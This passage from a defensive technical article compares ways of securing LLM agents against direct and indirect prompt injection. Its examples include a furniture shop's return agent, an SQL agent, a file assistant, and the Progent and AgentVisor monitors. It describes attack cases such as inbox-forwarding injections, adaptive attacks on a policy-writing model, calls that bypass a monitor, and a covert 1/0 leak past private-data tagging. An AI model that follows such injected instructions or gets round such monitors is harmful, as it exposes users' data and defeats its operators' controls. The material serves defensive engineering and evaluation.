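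    if not confirmed(session, order):  return confirmation_page(order)
    open_return(order, refund=order.price)
```

The customer's identity comes from her login session, so neither she nor the model can change it through what they write. If she gives her neighbour's order number, the query finds nothing, and she gets the same message as for a number that doesn't exist. She therefore doesn't learn whether the order is real. *API 01:2019 — Broken object level authorization* also recommends random, unpredictable IDs. These help but don't replace the ownership check, because the neighbour's order number may be on a delivery label in the hallway.

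The function `returnable` checks that the return period is still open and that nobody has already returned the item. The database should make this check and open the return in a single transaction. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both pass the check, and the shop might refund one sofa twice.

The code reads the price from the order, so the amount is no longer an argument. This is simpler than checking whether the model's figure is reasonable. Unlike the other checks, the limit on returns per customer is a rate limit. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* points out that rate limits don't prevent harmful actions, but reduce their number and give the operator more time to notice them.

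The same guide traces such harm to tools with too many functions, too many permissions or too much freedom to act without approval. It recommends running each action with the requesting user's rights and having the systems behind the agent authorise every request. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives similar advice. The shop could configure its database to return only the logged-in customer's rows. If a programmer then forgot the ownership condition in one function, the database would still not return the neighbour's order.

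Excessive agency was sixth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications and is third on the 2026 list. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says in the announcement by the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) that expert judgement and the record of real incidents agree most clearly on this risk.

Failed permission checks are also worth recording. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine their attacks, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. An honest customer may mistype an order number once or twice, but an account that tries ten orders belonging to other people is much more suspicious than one that sets off a text filter.

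### Queries that the model writes

An agent that writes its own database queries is harder to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe one that answers business questions, such as how salaries are distributed in a department, by writing SQL queries and then Python code to analyse the results. A hostile user might try to read, change or destroy data, or waste computing time.

Parameterised queries stop a user from slipping a command into a data field, but here the model writes the command itself. For a question about average pay in department C, it should write something like

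`SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE department = 'C'`

A hijacked model could instead write

`SELECT name, salary FROM staff`

Both are valid SQL, and a check of the syntax would accept both. With a template, the developer writes the command and leaves a gap for the value:

`SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff WHERE department = ?`

The code passes the model's value to the database as a query parameter, so the database treats whatever the model supplies as a department name.

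| Design | What a hostile user may achieve |
|---|---|
| Free-form queries, shared account with full rights | Read, change or delete anything in the database |
| Free-form queries, shared read-only account | Read anything in the database |
| Free-form queries, the user's own rights | Read what she may already read, or slow the database down |
| Template with bound values | Get this one answer for any value the code accepts |

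The code must still check that the user may see figures for the department before it runs the template. It should also refuse queries about very small groups, because the average salary in a department with one employee is that person's salary.

Templates can't answer questions nobody foresaw. For a company's analysts, free-form queries that run with each analyst's own access rights seem a reasonable compromise, provided the database also stops queries that run too long. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider SQL easier to contain than Python because it is a specialised language and databases already have access controls. They would run Python code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. A sandbox can keep the code from damaging other systems, but data can still leak through the answer or a chart.

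### Questions about other people

Another of their case studies is a booking assistant. One user reserves a table for six and, as a supposed dietary preference, asks for the allergies that other customers have recorded. Another asks whether a friend called John has any bookings this week, because she is planning a surprise party. Both messages concern bookings, so a topic classifier may well let them through.

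Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend applying least privilege by giving the agent the same access to the calendar as the user it is acting for. If she can't open John's calendar, the agent can't either, even if she tells it a convincing story about the party. They expect the agent to remain just as useful. David C reports a general form of the rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's.

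The company still has to decide what each user may know. An assistant that arranges meetings has to check when colleagues are free, so a user could ask about every hour of John's week and work out when he is busy. Many offices already share that information. If the tool returns only free time slots, the user won't learn what John is doing.

Least privilege also doesn't stop every indirect injection. Instructions hidden in a hotel's description could make the agent book an expensive suite, which the user has permission to book but didn't want.

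### Who should confirm

The application can ask a person to confirm actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to undo, even when the user has the right to take them. Who should confirm depends on whom the confirmation is meant to protect.

If a customer has pasted a malicious message that would cancel her order, asking her to confirm on a page showing the order's details gives her a chance to stop it. Ordinary code should build this page from the order record, because a hijacked model could describe the cancellation as a change of delivery date. The click on the confirmation button should also go straight to the shop's code, because an injection can affect a model's decision about whether a "yes" in the chat counts as confirmation.

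This does not protect the shop from a hostile customer, because she will confirm her own attack. The shop needs approval from someone else, such as a member of staff, and its code should determine which returns require it.

People who approve many requests tend to get careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that reviewers may approve unsafe actions when they are tired or overloaded, and may stop reading requests if they find them annoying. Having someone approve every step of the SQL agent's work would be impractical, because every question and every new query adds steps. Even an attentive reviewer can miss data hidden in an email as invisible characters, or fail to understand a computer command. The paper cites research on mental fatigue but gives no figures for how often reviewers approve an agent's harmful actions.

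The shop should therefore send as few returns as possible to its staff for review. If it handles 200 returns a day and only 5% exceed the price limit, staff review ten and can probably give each one proper attention.

### Rules for every tool call

Checks inside individual functions are hard to oversee when an agent has dozens of tools. A policy monitor sits between the model and the tools and applies one set of rules to every call. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a monitor of this kind. Each rule allows or forbids a tool under certain conditions on its arguments. For a customer with three orders, the rules for returns could be:

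```
forbid start_return when not (order_id in [10482211, 10519034, 10533870])
allow  start_return when order_id in [10482211, 10519034, 10533870]
```

When the model proposes a call, Progent decides in four steps.

1. It collects the rules for that tool.
2. It tries the "forbid" rules first, and blocks the call if one of them matches.
3. It then tries the "allow" rules, and lets the call through if one of them matches.
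4. If no rule matches, it blocks the call.

This decision doesn't involve a language model. By default, the agent gets an error message when a call is blocked and can try something else. The conditions compare arguments with fixed values, lists and patterns, so a rule can't look up who owns an order. The shop's code would have to insert the customer's order numbers into the rule when she logs in.

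Shi and colleagues designed Progent mainly for assistants whose tasks vary too much for one fixed policy. An LLM therefore writes a policy for each task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In their example, a user asks an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the LLM proposes adding those tools. One of those emails contains an injection telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

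Let `A(P)` be the set of calls that policy `P` allows, and let `P'` be the proposed new policy. If

`A(P') ⊆ A(P)`

the change only removes permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval. To find out, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. The solver looks for a call that `P'` allows and `P` doesn't. Even if the injection tricks the LLM into proposing permission to forward the inbox, the permission can't take effect without approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of the changes needed approval.

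The design assumes an honest user. If a hostile customer asks to return her neighbour's sofa, the policy may well permit the return, because the LLM writes it from her request. To prevent this, the furniture shop would have to rely on what Shi and colleagues call generic policies, which people write by hand and Progent applies before the LLM's policy.

A call that a generic policy forbids stays forbidden. The paper's formula for this guarantee also implies that no call can run unless the generic policy allows it. In the paper's algorithm, however, a call that the generic policy doesn't cover passes to the LLM's policy, which may allow it. The shop should therefore forbid unwanted calls explicitly or not use the LLM's policy.

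### Broken monitors and loose policies

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o against indirect injections. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate, measured over attack cases, fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another collection of test attacks on agents, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. They approved every policy change automatically to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the LLM's first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. Human review of the first policy and every expansion reduced it to zero, but they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never permit payments to arbitrary recipients.

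An attack can still succeed because the monitor fails and lets a harmful call `c` run although `c ∉ A(P)`. It can also succeed when the monitor works correctly but the policy is too permissive, so that `c ∈ A(P)`.

Most of Progent's remaining failures on ASB were of the second kind. The attackers' tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools, so the policies written by the LLM allowed them. Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to zero by using additional knowledge to write policies by hand. On AgentDojo, automatic approval also sometimes widened a policy enough to allow an attack.

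Calls can also bypass the monitor. Progent can run as a proxy, a separate server between an existing agent and its tools, but some agents have built-in tools whose calls never pass through that server, so even a perfect policy can't block them. To check those calls, the developer would have to install Progent inside the agent's own code.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent's guarantees because they depend on handwritten policies being complete and correct, and people easily make mistakes in writing them. It also notes that Progent doesn't address attacks on the agent's text replies, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge.

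A developer can test for the two causes separately. To test the monitor, they can send it many calls outside the policy and confirm that none runs. To test the policy, someone who knows the business has to look for harmful calls that it allows. For the shop, these might include a return of the customer's own sofa two years after delivery.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on the LLM that updates the policies, but these raised the attack success rate only slightly. Adaptive attacks had beaten most of twelve published defences, so an independent test was worthwhile. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent.

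The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write the policies. It combined the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with all the injection tasks. Everything was run three times, first without a defence, then with Progent against a standard attack, and finally with Progent against an adaptive one. The adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had permission, to try to get the policy-writing model to allow it.

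| Environment | Undefended, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean attack success rate | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Mean share of user tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that its milder wording was also less likely to make the agent carry out the harmful action. Its low average may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the defence.

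In the banking environment, the attack's success rate nearly doubled, rising by 1.8 points. The paper describes this as within one standard deviation, but the rise is larger than both standard deviations it reports (0.7 and 1.3). Three runs are too few to tell whether the rise is real. The workspace environment doesn't help with the comparison, because the small model did not follow the injections there even without a defence.

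Progent also made the agent complete two fifths fewer tasks and required about 15 times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues, who used GPT-4o, saw no comparable loss. A weak model may write policies that block legitimate steps, so part of the loss probably comes from the choice of model.

Narisetty and colleagues don't separate the attacks that still succeeded into those caused by monitor failures and those allowed by loose policies. They also didn't test attacks that use only permitted calls, or attacks optimised with access to the model's internals. For the furniture shop, the first of these untested attacks matters more, because a hostile customer would look for ways to do harm with the calls she is allowed to trigger. Like Progent's original tests, this one covered only indirect injection.

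### A second model as the monitor

AgentVisor, by Ying and colleagues, is designed for direct injection as well. Its monitor, a second language model, reads the system prompt, the user's message, a short record of earlier steps and the proposed tool call, and applies three checks in order.

1. Suitability: does the system prompt permit this tool for this assistant?
2. Taint: does the call serve what the user asked for?
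3. Integrity: do the arguments match the user's request and the earlier steps?

If a check fails, the monitor explains why, and the agent gets one chance to propose a better call.

The AgentVisor evaluation used 4,900 direct-injection cases built from seven language tasks, in which the attacker tries to make the agent do one task in place of another. Without a defence, the seven kinds of attack succeeded in 83% to 97% of cases on GPT-4o, but none succeeded with AgentVisor. Removing the suitability check raised the attack success rate to 38.95%.

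When AgentVisor only blocked bad calls, the agent completed none of the legitimate tasks under direct attack, because it rejected the whole message if any part was malicious. With the correction step, which lets the agent propose a second call, it completed 85.56% in the same experiment. However, the second proposal runs without another audit, so the published procedure would execute a harmful call if a hijacked model repeated it. This didn't lead to any successful direct attacks in the experiments, but a developer could easily close the gap by checking the second proposal too.

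Returning the neighbour's sofa would be a harder test than these language tasks. The suitability check considers the system prompt and the tool's name, but not the arguments. The other two checks consider the arguments, but compare them with the customer's request instead of the system prompt. If she asks to return order 10777342, the call passes all three checks because the returns tool is suitable, the call serves her request and the number matches the one she typed. None of the checks looks up the order's owner in the database.

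## What the restriction costs, and what looser designs protect

An action selector protects the furniture shop by refusing everything that isn't on its list, including many reasonable requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the pattern to only two of their ten case studies, the furniture retailer's chatbot and an assistant that manages files.

Suppose a customer with a narrow doorway asks whether the legs of her sofa unscrew. Nobody foresaw this question, so none of the twelve actions answers it, and the best the model can do is choose `contact_staff`. The shop could collect such questions and add actions for the common ones, but someone would have to write and review each one.

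The pattern also can't handle a task whose next step depends on a result. If a customer writes "Cancel the lamp if it won't arrive before Friday", the model would need the delivery date to decide, but it never sees results. A programmer could write one action that checks the date and then cancels, but would need another action for every other condition. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that if the model in their SQL agent never sees a query's results, it can't judge whether they answer the user's question.

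Open-ended search is harder still, because the model has to read the material to know what is relevant.

### A file assistant in five designs

A user might ask the file assistant to find every tax-related PDF on her computer and move them into one folder. She has full rights to her own files, so the likely attacker is someone who wrote or named a file she downloaded. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare five designs for this assistant.

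| Design | Usefulness | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the shell, which runs any typed command | Can in principle do every task, but may delete files by mistake | Instructions in any file it reads could make it run arbitrary code |
| Full access, with the user confirming each command | Many confirmations, which most users can't judge | An attacker can make a harmful command look innocent |
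| Hard-coded commands | Loses most of the ability to search by meaning | None from the files, because the model never reads them |
| A few commands chosen before reading any files | Fails if the right command depends on an earlier result | An attacker can misuse the chosen commands |
| One isolated model per file | Works if the task splits into separate decisions about each file | A malicious file can affect only what happens to itself |

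An assistant limited to a few shell commands can still be unsafe. The command `find` searches for files, but it can also run a program on each file it finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend replacing it with a tool that can only search. Even `find` and `mv`, which moves files, are dangerous together if an attacker can influence what the assistant searches for and where it moves the results. The assistant could move private documents to a public network drive.

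With hard-coded commands, the assistant could move every PDF with "tax" in its name, but it would miss a tax return called `scan_0417.pdf`. The last design can find that file. A separate model reads each PDF and can answer only true or false, and the assistant moves the files marked true without reading them. A malicious file can still end up in the tax folder, but it can't affect any other file. This design wouldn't suit a request to find two contracts that contradict each other, because no model reads both.

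### Four looser patterns

Four of the paper's patterns let an agent do more than choose from a list, while still limiting what instructions in its data can make it do.

In plan-then-execute, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before the agent reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to her boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then send an email to the boss's address. Instructions hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third call, but they can change the text of the email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) therefore recommends further protection, such as giving each step access only to the tool it needs. It also suggests letting the agent make a new plan when a step fails. Replanning makes the agent less rigid, but if the planner reads untrusted results first, instructions in those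 results can influence the new plan.

Map-reduce uses a separate, isolated model for each document, as the file assistant's last design does, and then combines the answers. Ordinary code can combine them, or a model can do so after a check that each answer is in a form that can't contain instructions, such as a number.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. It separates a privileged model from a quarantined one, as do the three agents by Jacob and colleagues, whose privileged models received only typed values. In another version, the privileged model never receives the quarantined model's output. The quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text, might find an email address in a document and store it as `$VAR`. The privileged model outputs an instruction to send a message to `$VAR`, and ordinary code fills in the address, though an attacker can still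 supply the wrong one.

In code-then-execute, the model writes a whole program before the agent reads untrusted data. The program can call tools and quarantined models, and it can contain conditions, so it could cover the customer who wants to cancel her lamp:

```
order = find_order("lamp")
if order.delivery_date >= friday:
    cancel(order)
```

The program compares the date, so the model doesn't need to see it. This works only for conditions the model can write down in advance.

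| Pattern | Does it stop instructions in the data? | Does it stop a hostile user? |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Yes, if no results return to the model | It limits her to the listed actions |
| Plan-then-execute | They can't add actions, but can change the values passed between steps | No |
| Map-reduce | They can affect only the answer about their own document | No |
| Dual LLM | They can't choose actions, but can corrupt the quarantined model's answers | No |
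| Code-then-execute | They can't change the program, but can corrupt the values it uses | No |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that plan-then-execute doesn't prevent injections in the user's prompt. The reason is the order in which the text arrives. If `x` is the user's message, `d` the data, `P` the plan and `r` the result, then

`P = plan(x)`

`r = run(P, d)`

The data appears only in the second line, so it can't change the plan. The user's message appears in the first line, and the application can't leave it out because the planner would have no task. If a customer asks to return her neighbour's sofa, a planner working correctly writes a plan to look up the neighbour's order and open a return. The plan is then fixed, so the data can't disrupt her attack.

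The other three looser patterns have the same weakness, because the user's message determines what the agent tries to do. The message also determines what an action selector does, but the developer has written every possible outcome. A planner can call any of its tools with any arguments, so an agent with a hostile user still needs permission checks on every call.

### Machine-checked verdicts

Arguments about such designs are easy to get wrong. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) contains proofs about 25 small example agents. The proofs take up about 31,600 lines, and the proof checker Isabelle verified every step.

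Dongol asks whether an injection can reveal private data that the agent wouldn't otherwise reveal. Banning all disclosure of private data would be too strict. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker who gets the calendar through an injection gains nothing, because a genuine request would have worked too. But if the injection also gets the assistant to send a password reset code, the attacker learns something no genuine request would reveal.

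The proofs therefore compare each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Take two runs of an agent with the same input from the attacker but different secrets, `s₁` and `s₂`. If the attacker observes something different in the two runs, the agent leaks the pair `(s₁, s₂)`. The agent is relatively secure if

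`leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference)`

which means that any two secrets the attacker can tell apart by injection, they could also have told apart without one, though perhaps with a different input.

This definition can be too permissive. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guessed PIN is right, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole PIN. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because an attacker could already distinguish any two PINs by guessing one of them to the reference agent. Dongol also defines a stricter version that rules out this real agent.

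Ten of the 25 agents are relatively secure, though for some of them the proof covers only one attack. Nine leak, and the result for the other six depends on conditions such as whether the attacker can see refused requests or the timing of messages.

One of the leaks affects agents that tag private data. CaMeL, a code-then-execute system by Debenedetti and colleagues, attaches tags to values and checks them before each tool call. In Dongol's simplified version, a quarantined model can read Alice's private notes as well as the attacker's email, and the monitor refuses to send the attacker any value tagged as private. The plan contains a branch:

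```
if answer == "yes": send(attacker, 1)
else:               send(attacker, 0)
```

An injection in the email can make the quarantined model answer "yes" only if the notes contain a certain fact. The program then sends 1 or 0 depending on the answer. Both values are constants in the program, so they have no private tag and pass the check, but the attacker can tell from the value whether the notes contain the fact. The tags record where a value came from, but not which private information determined whether the program sent it. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to tag values with the conditions that led to them, which Dongol leaves for future work.

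Dongol also proves that a simple rule prevents leaks from a large class of injections. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof covers any plan, provided that each injection makes only one call and that the time at which the model obeys it doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. It also assumes that the attacker doesn't see refusals or exact timing.

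This rule also makes agents less useful, because an assistant that loses its email tool when it reads an email can no longer reply. The definition of relative security doesn't count this loss, since the reference agent has the same monitor and can't reply either. Even a monitor that blocks every call meets the definition, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

If Alice approves the next email without approving its exact text, an injection can use that approval to send something else. Approving the exact text prevents this, although the timing of the reply may still reveal something.

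None of these verdicts covers direct injection. Dongol's attacker writes text that the agent reads but can't influence the plan, whereas the shop's customer supplies the request that the plan is based on. The proofs also don't cover attacks that cause harm without revealing data, such as cancelling someone's order.

### Guarantees or good odds

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They expect better models and detection to help but not to remove the uncertainty, so they recommend building agents for specific applications.

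The opposing view is that many uses don't need a guarantee. Training has greatly reduced the success rate of direct attacks since that paper appeared, and a shop already accepts some losses from theft and fraud. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts a year to get a $50 voucher from an agent, and one in 10,000 succeeds. The expected loss is

`10,000 × 0.0001 × $50 = $50`

which is probably less than the cost of turning away customers with unusual requests.

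This calculation assumes that a success doesn't help the next attacker. If someone posts a working message online and thousands of people copy it, the loss could be a thousand times larger before the shop notices. A limit on vouchers would contain that loss, and staff could cancel vouchers afterwards, but they couldn't undo the disclosure of a customer's address. Making attacks less likely to succeed therefore seems good enough when the loss is small, limited and reversible, but it is a poor substitute for a permission check that doesn't inconvenience honest customers.

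OpenAI relies heavily on training its models to recognise and ignore injections, and on automated systems that look for new attacks and block them. But it doesn't present these as sufficient, and adds protections such as sandboxes. In its advice on links, OpenAI calls the defence of agents "an ongoing security engineering problem, not a one-time fix".

### Advice to developers

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, an undated guide now filed with its older products, recommends using structured outputs, such as enums and fixed schemas, between an agent's steps. It tells developers to take only specific fields from outside text, so that untrusted data never directly drives the agent's behaviour. OpenAI says structured outputs and isolation greatly reduce the risk when arbitrary text influences tool calls, but don't fully remove it.

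The guide also warns against putting untrusted input into developer messages, because the model gives them priority over the user's. A furniture shop that inserts a customer's chosen nickname into its developer message would give her words more authority than if she had typed them in the chat. OpenAI tells developers to let users confirm every operation of certain tools, which protects the user but not the shop. OpenAI separately recommends limiting the length of users' messages. Shorter messages leave less room for elaborate attacks, though the one that exploited Lenovo's chatbot had only 400 characters.

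OpenAI's guide calls better instructions and examples the best remedy for an agent that offers refunds it shouldn't. That advice concerns misunderstandings and ambiguous requests, and clearer instructions may well prevent most of those. But the shop needs a rule that its code enforces to stop a customer who wants an undeserved refund. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports seemingly conflicting advice from Amazon's cloud division AWS and the security training organisation SANS, which regard prompt instructions as mere suggestions and recommend default-deny, which blocks everything that the developer hasn't explicitly allowed.

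Government agencies mostly favour restriction. On 1 May, CISA (2026) announced guidance it had written with ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, and other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It says developers should define explicit control flows, and organisations should start with limited access and autonomy and expand them gradually. It also recommends an instruction hierarchy and injection filters, but as part of a layered defence. For repetitive tasks, it suggests considering whether something other than an agent would be less risky. For product returns, that might be a link to an ordinary form.

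In August, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the centre wants organisations to ask first how much autonomy a system needs. The centre also warns them not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards. David C, who works there, had gone further in December 2025, writing that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

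### Choosing a design

A developer can choose a design by working out who might attack, what the agent can do that its user can't, and whether the requests can be listed.

1. Find out whose words reach the model. If they include text by strangers, such as reviews or emails, the design has to deal with indirect injection. If customers or other outsiders type to the agent, assume that some of them are hostile.
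2. Compare the agent's powers with the user's. Where the agent can do more, reduce its rights to hers or have code check each use. If no code can decide who deserves an action, such as a goodwill refund, leave the decision to staff.
3. Collect real requests and try to cover them with a short list of actions. If the list covers most of them, use an action selector and send the rest to a person or an ordinary search page.
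4. If no list is good enough, use the most restrictive pattern that can still do the task. Plan-then-execute suits a fixed series of steps, and code-then-execute suits steps with conditions. Map-reduce suits separate judgements about many documents, and a dual LLM suits text that the agent must process and pass on. None of these replaces the checks in the second step.
5. If the agent has to read untrusted text freely and then decide what to do, allow it only actions whose worst result is cheap and reversible. If that makes it useless, don't use an LLM for the task.

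The answers lead to different designs for three of the agents that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss.

| Agent | Likely attacker | Powers beyond the user's | Can the developer list the requests? | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture shop's support agent | A customer | Access to every order, unless the shop restricts it | Mostly | Action selector |
| File assistant | The author of a downloaded file | None | No | One isolated model per file |
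| SQL agent for a company's analysts | An employee, or someone who can write to the database | Access to everyone's salary, if it uses a shared account | No | Code-then-execute, with the employee's own database rights |

A company can also divide the work between two agents. The furniture shop could keep the action selector for orders and returns, and let a second agent use the shop's product pages to answer questions about narrow doorways. If the second agent has no access to orders or customer data, a customer who takes it over can make it write something embarrassing or untrue, but she can't use it to see or change her neighbour's order.
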